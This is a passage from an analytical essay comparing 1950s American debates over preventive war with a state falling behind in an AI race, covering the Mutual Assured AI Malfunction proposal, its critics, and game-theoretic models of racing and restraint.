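The Soviet Union of 1954 is a closer parallel. It was behind the United States, it had nuclear weapons, and some American officers had talked openly of attacking it. The State Department wanted NSC 5440 to warn that Soviet leaders might strike first if they expected an American attack. They never struck first, perhaps partly because they were catching up and each year of waiting left them safer. A state falling further behind in AI could not expect waiting to make it safer.

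### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for handling this danger came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival turn an AI lead into lasting dominance. Other states would disable the rival's project, perhaps by hacking into it to spoil a model's training, or in extreme cases by destroying data centres. If every government expected this, none would dare to race for superintelligence alone. They called the arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear deterrence.

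In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explained how governments could make such threats more orderly. Governments would tell each other which kinds of AI work they could not tolerate, and would respond to that work in steps, from mild sabotage upwards. They would avoid protecting their own AI projects so heavily that rivals saw it as a drastic escalation, and would eventually add inspections. They would mainly try to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the most plausible way for a small lead to become overwhelming.

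They describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In the terms of the 1950s debate, MAIM is closer to prevention, because training an AI model is not an attack and does not prove that one is coming. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so it was a much safer target than China or the United States would be.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", which would make sabotage self-defence. Orvil Anderson reasoned the same way about an enemy's bombers. Hendrycks and Khoja have a somewhat better case, because they fear a weapon that could end nuclear deterrence within months or a few years of a recursion. But like Anderson, they treat power that a rival does not yet have as if the rival had already used it.

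*Superintelligence Strategy* warns that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer "outright preventive war" if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The paper offers Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a way to make such a war less likely.

### Would the threat work?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence through many small advances, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney make this point, among other objections, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They also doubt that rivals could see what was happening inside a hidden project or judge how dangerous it was. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague limits can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken the grid down. This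 is a fair point about deliberate aggression, but a vague limit is less useful against a government that crosses it without realising.

MAIM is also most relevant if AI improves fast enough to frighten the trailing state but slowly enough for it to react. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis objected in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM* that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. They reply that most projections give months or years. Delaney points out that if progress is slow, rivals may keep up, leaving nobody with a decisive advantage.

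Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A country that gives up its AI programme under threat loses what it would have lost in an attack, so it might as well continue and hope not to be attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still push a determined rival towards safer methods and force it to spend money on protection. They doubt that any government would continue whatever the consequences, but here they defend sabotage mostly as a way to slow a rival down.

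The leading state could also deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, since the project fails either way. The damage to the project does not depend on these things, but the victim might still guess who was responsible and hit back.

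Mazarr's main complaint in his later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first a policy. Hendrycks and his colleagues want AI projects to stay easy to destroy, while Eisenhower's government tried to make its bombers better able to survive an attack. Mazarr instead wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to make their own programmes and societies resilient. He admits that they do not trust each other enough for promises alone to solve the problem.

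Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Good security removes a frightened rival's mildest options first, so it is safest when the rival also has good reason to believe that its own nuclear deterrent will survive.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best defence is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Governments that fear a rival's AI will think about sabotage whether or not anyone has written a doctrine for it.

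Delaney estimated how likely this is. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thought there was a 60 percent chance that China would attack in ways that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of the whole sequence. These are one researcher's guesses, but they also imply about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China makes such an attack and the United States does not back down, which is about two-thirds as likely as the outcome in which it does.

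### Would a trailing state really attack?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) addresses Americans who want a crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the wartime atomic bomb project. Supporters of such a programme assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that China and Russia would therefore see the American project as a threat to their survival, and might risk war to stop it.

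A full nuclear exchange would be as bad for China as submission. But its leaders might think a limited attack, using hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, would stay limited because the Americans also wanted to avoid nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players in a game do not face real retaliation, so this is weak evidence that governments would do the same.

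They see three ways the United States could run its project without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its energy use, buildings and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might think its chance of winning was good enough that it need not go to war, but that would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

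If China can steal American models, the United States loses its lead, but if China cannot, it has more reason to attack. Theft gives a state that is behind a substitute for war. Soviet spies obtained important secrets from the Manhattan Project, which helped the Soviet Union catch up without fighting. American officers in 1954 had no such substitute, because stealing the designs of Soviet bombs would not have eliminated the bombs.

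Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful that a trailing state would attack. They think an AI race could cause a war, but they give several reasons to doubt that it would be a preventive one. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme. And it is hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless.

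The fear of nuclear war is the most durable of these reasons. Disbelief would fade as AI improved, and political leaders already talk as if the stakes were enormous. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also accept that states might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, especially if those states could see an intelligence explosion under way. Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike, which suggests that a frightened government would begin with a limited step. But the United States was the stronger side, and it still came close to war.

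A war could also start over Taiwan and its chip factories. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Delaney notes that attacks on AI facilities in the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting had already begun.

A state losing ground could also respond without attacking anyone. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might want to automate the decision to launch its nuclear weapons, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. That could protect its ability to retaliate, but it would also raise the risk of a nuclear war that nobody chose.

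### Does the size of the disaster matter?

Eisenhower's strongest argument was that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that fear of a catastrophe would not slow an AI race, even if the possible catastrophe were much larger.

Tan begins with a nuclear first strike for comparison. Let I be the cost of acting, D the damage if the strike fails, and π the chance that it succeeds. A successful strike wins a prize worth V, and waiting is worth zero because deterrence keeps the peace. The attacker breaks even when π × V − (1 − π) × D − I = 0, so the prize has to be worth at least

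V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

With I = 1 and D = 100, a strike with an even chance of success needs a prize of (1 + 50) / 0.5, or 102. At a 90 percent chance of success, the required prize falls to about 12. A larger D raises the required prize, which is how the fear of retaliation restrains an attacker.

In the AI race, two states are deciding whether to deploy AGI before it is known to be safe. D is now the damage from AGI that escapes human control, and π is the chance that it turns out to be safe. Tan assumes that an escaped AGI would ruin both states equally, whichever built it. A state therefore expects to lose (1 − π) × D whether it deploys first or waits and lets its rival deploy, so the loss cancels out when it compares the two choices. If the winner takes everything, the prize needed to justify going first is only I / π, which is 2 when π is 1/2.

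But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds 102, as in the nuclear case. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region", because each state would race even though it expected to end up worse off than if AGI had never existed. A larger D widens this region and does nothing to stop the race.

The algebra is correct, but the cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one state waits, the other will certainly deploy. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability h and otherwise also waits, in which case no disaster happens. The required prize becomes (I + (1 − h) × (1 − π) × D) / π. With the same numbers and even odds of safe AGI, the results are as follows.

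| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Prize needed to justify going first |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 50% | 52 |
| 0% | 102 |

Even a one in ten chance that the rival will hold back makes the required prize six times as large. The size of the disaster matters again once a state thinks its own restraint might prevent it.

This also explains why Katzke and Futerman reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does. In their example, read as their argument requires, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than one in two. Their case for trust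 therefore depends on the belief that winning the race would be nearly as bad as losing it.

Restraint is also possible in other models. In a 2025 RAND study, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon modelled the race. According to Tan, they found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that they studied the choice made before a race has begun. Root also found that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

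D matters again in Tan's model if a state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. The state then has an extra reason to go first, which can make the race worse. With D = 100 and a safety advantage of only ten percentage points, it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. A state that had cut corners to catch up should see a reason to hold back, though governments rarely admit to themselves that a rival is more careful than they are. If it gave its own system a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 60 percent, the required prize would rise from 2 to 22.

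The cancellation does not apply to a trailing state that is considering an attack, because Tan's model is about deploying AGI first, and retaliation would fall on the attacker because it had attacked. The nuclear formula applies, with one change. Tan's nuclear state loses nothing by waiting, but the trailing state expects some loss W, which is subtracted from the top of the fraction. With an even chance of success, the prize needed to justify an attack falls to zero once W reaches 51. If subjection to the rival would be as bad as a failed attack, W reaches 51 when the chance of subjection is 51 percent. With a 90 percent chance of success, an 11 percent chance of subjection is enough. The trailing state would still fear retaliation, but it would weigh that against its fear of subjection.

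Inspections could calm such a state while neither side was close to AGI, but Tan warns that they could also start a final sprint, because a state that learned its rival was close to AGI might deploy an unsafe system of its own in self-defence. Tan proposes sharing the benefits so that coming second is bearable. In the example with even odds, the winner would have to promise the loser about 49.5 percent of the prize and keep that promise after becoming strong enough to break it, which is the commitment problem again.

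### Which of Eisenhower's reasons would it share?

Like Eisenhower, the trailing state would fear retaliation for an open attack, and with at least as much reason. But Eisenhower was comparing war with an uneasy peace in which the United States kept its independence. A government that expects to lose its independence may accept risks that he would not. Fear of retaliation would also do less to deter sabotage that the state believed nobody could trace.

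A state that is falling behind would have doubts about success similar to Eisenhower's. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think an attack would be easier, because the data centres are huge and give off a lot of heat, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. The trailing state would also need to achieve less than the American officers who wanted to remove the Soviet threat for good. If it were six months behind, it could draw level by delaying its rival for six months. But it would probably have to attack again once the rival had rebuilt, and would then face better defences and an angrier government.

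Allies would restrain a state that is falling behind in AI much less than they restrained Eisenhower. He needed foreign airfields, but China has only one formal defence ally, North Korea, and would need nobody's permission to hack an American laboratory. Allied governments might do more to restrain the leading state. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a country's friends to be gravely concerned if it began an intelligence recursion, because they would also suffer if it lost control of the result.

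Eisenhower and his advisers also doubted that the danger was certain, and this may matter most. They hoped that the Soviet Union would change and trusted deterrence to work until it did. A trailing state could reasonably hope that it can copy its rival's advances, that superintelligence will arrive slowly, or that nuclear deterrence will survive. Mazarr expects AI to improve in many uneven steps, so that no single moment gives one country complete superiority. He says most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

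The leading state could easily weaken those hopes. Katzke and Futerman point to a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In it, he called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and looked forward to an "eternal 1991", a year that governments in Moscow and Beijing associate with the end of the Soviet state.
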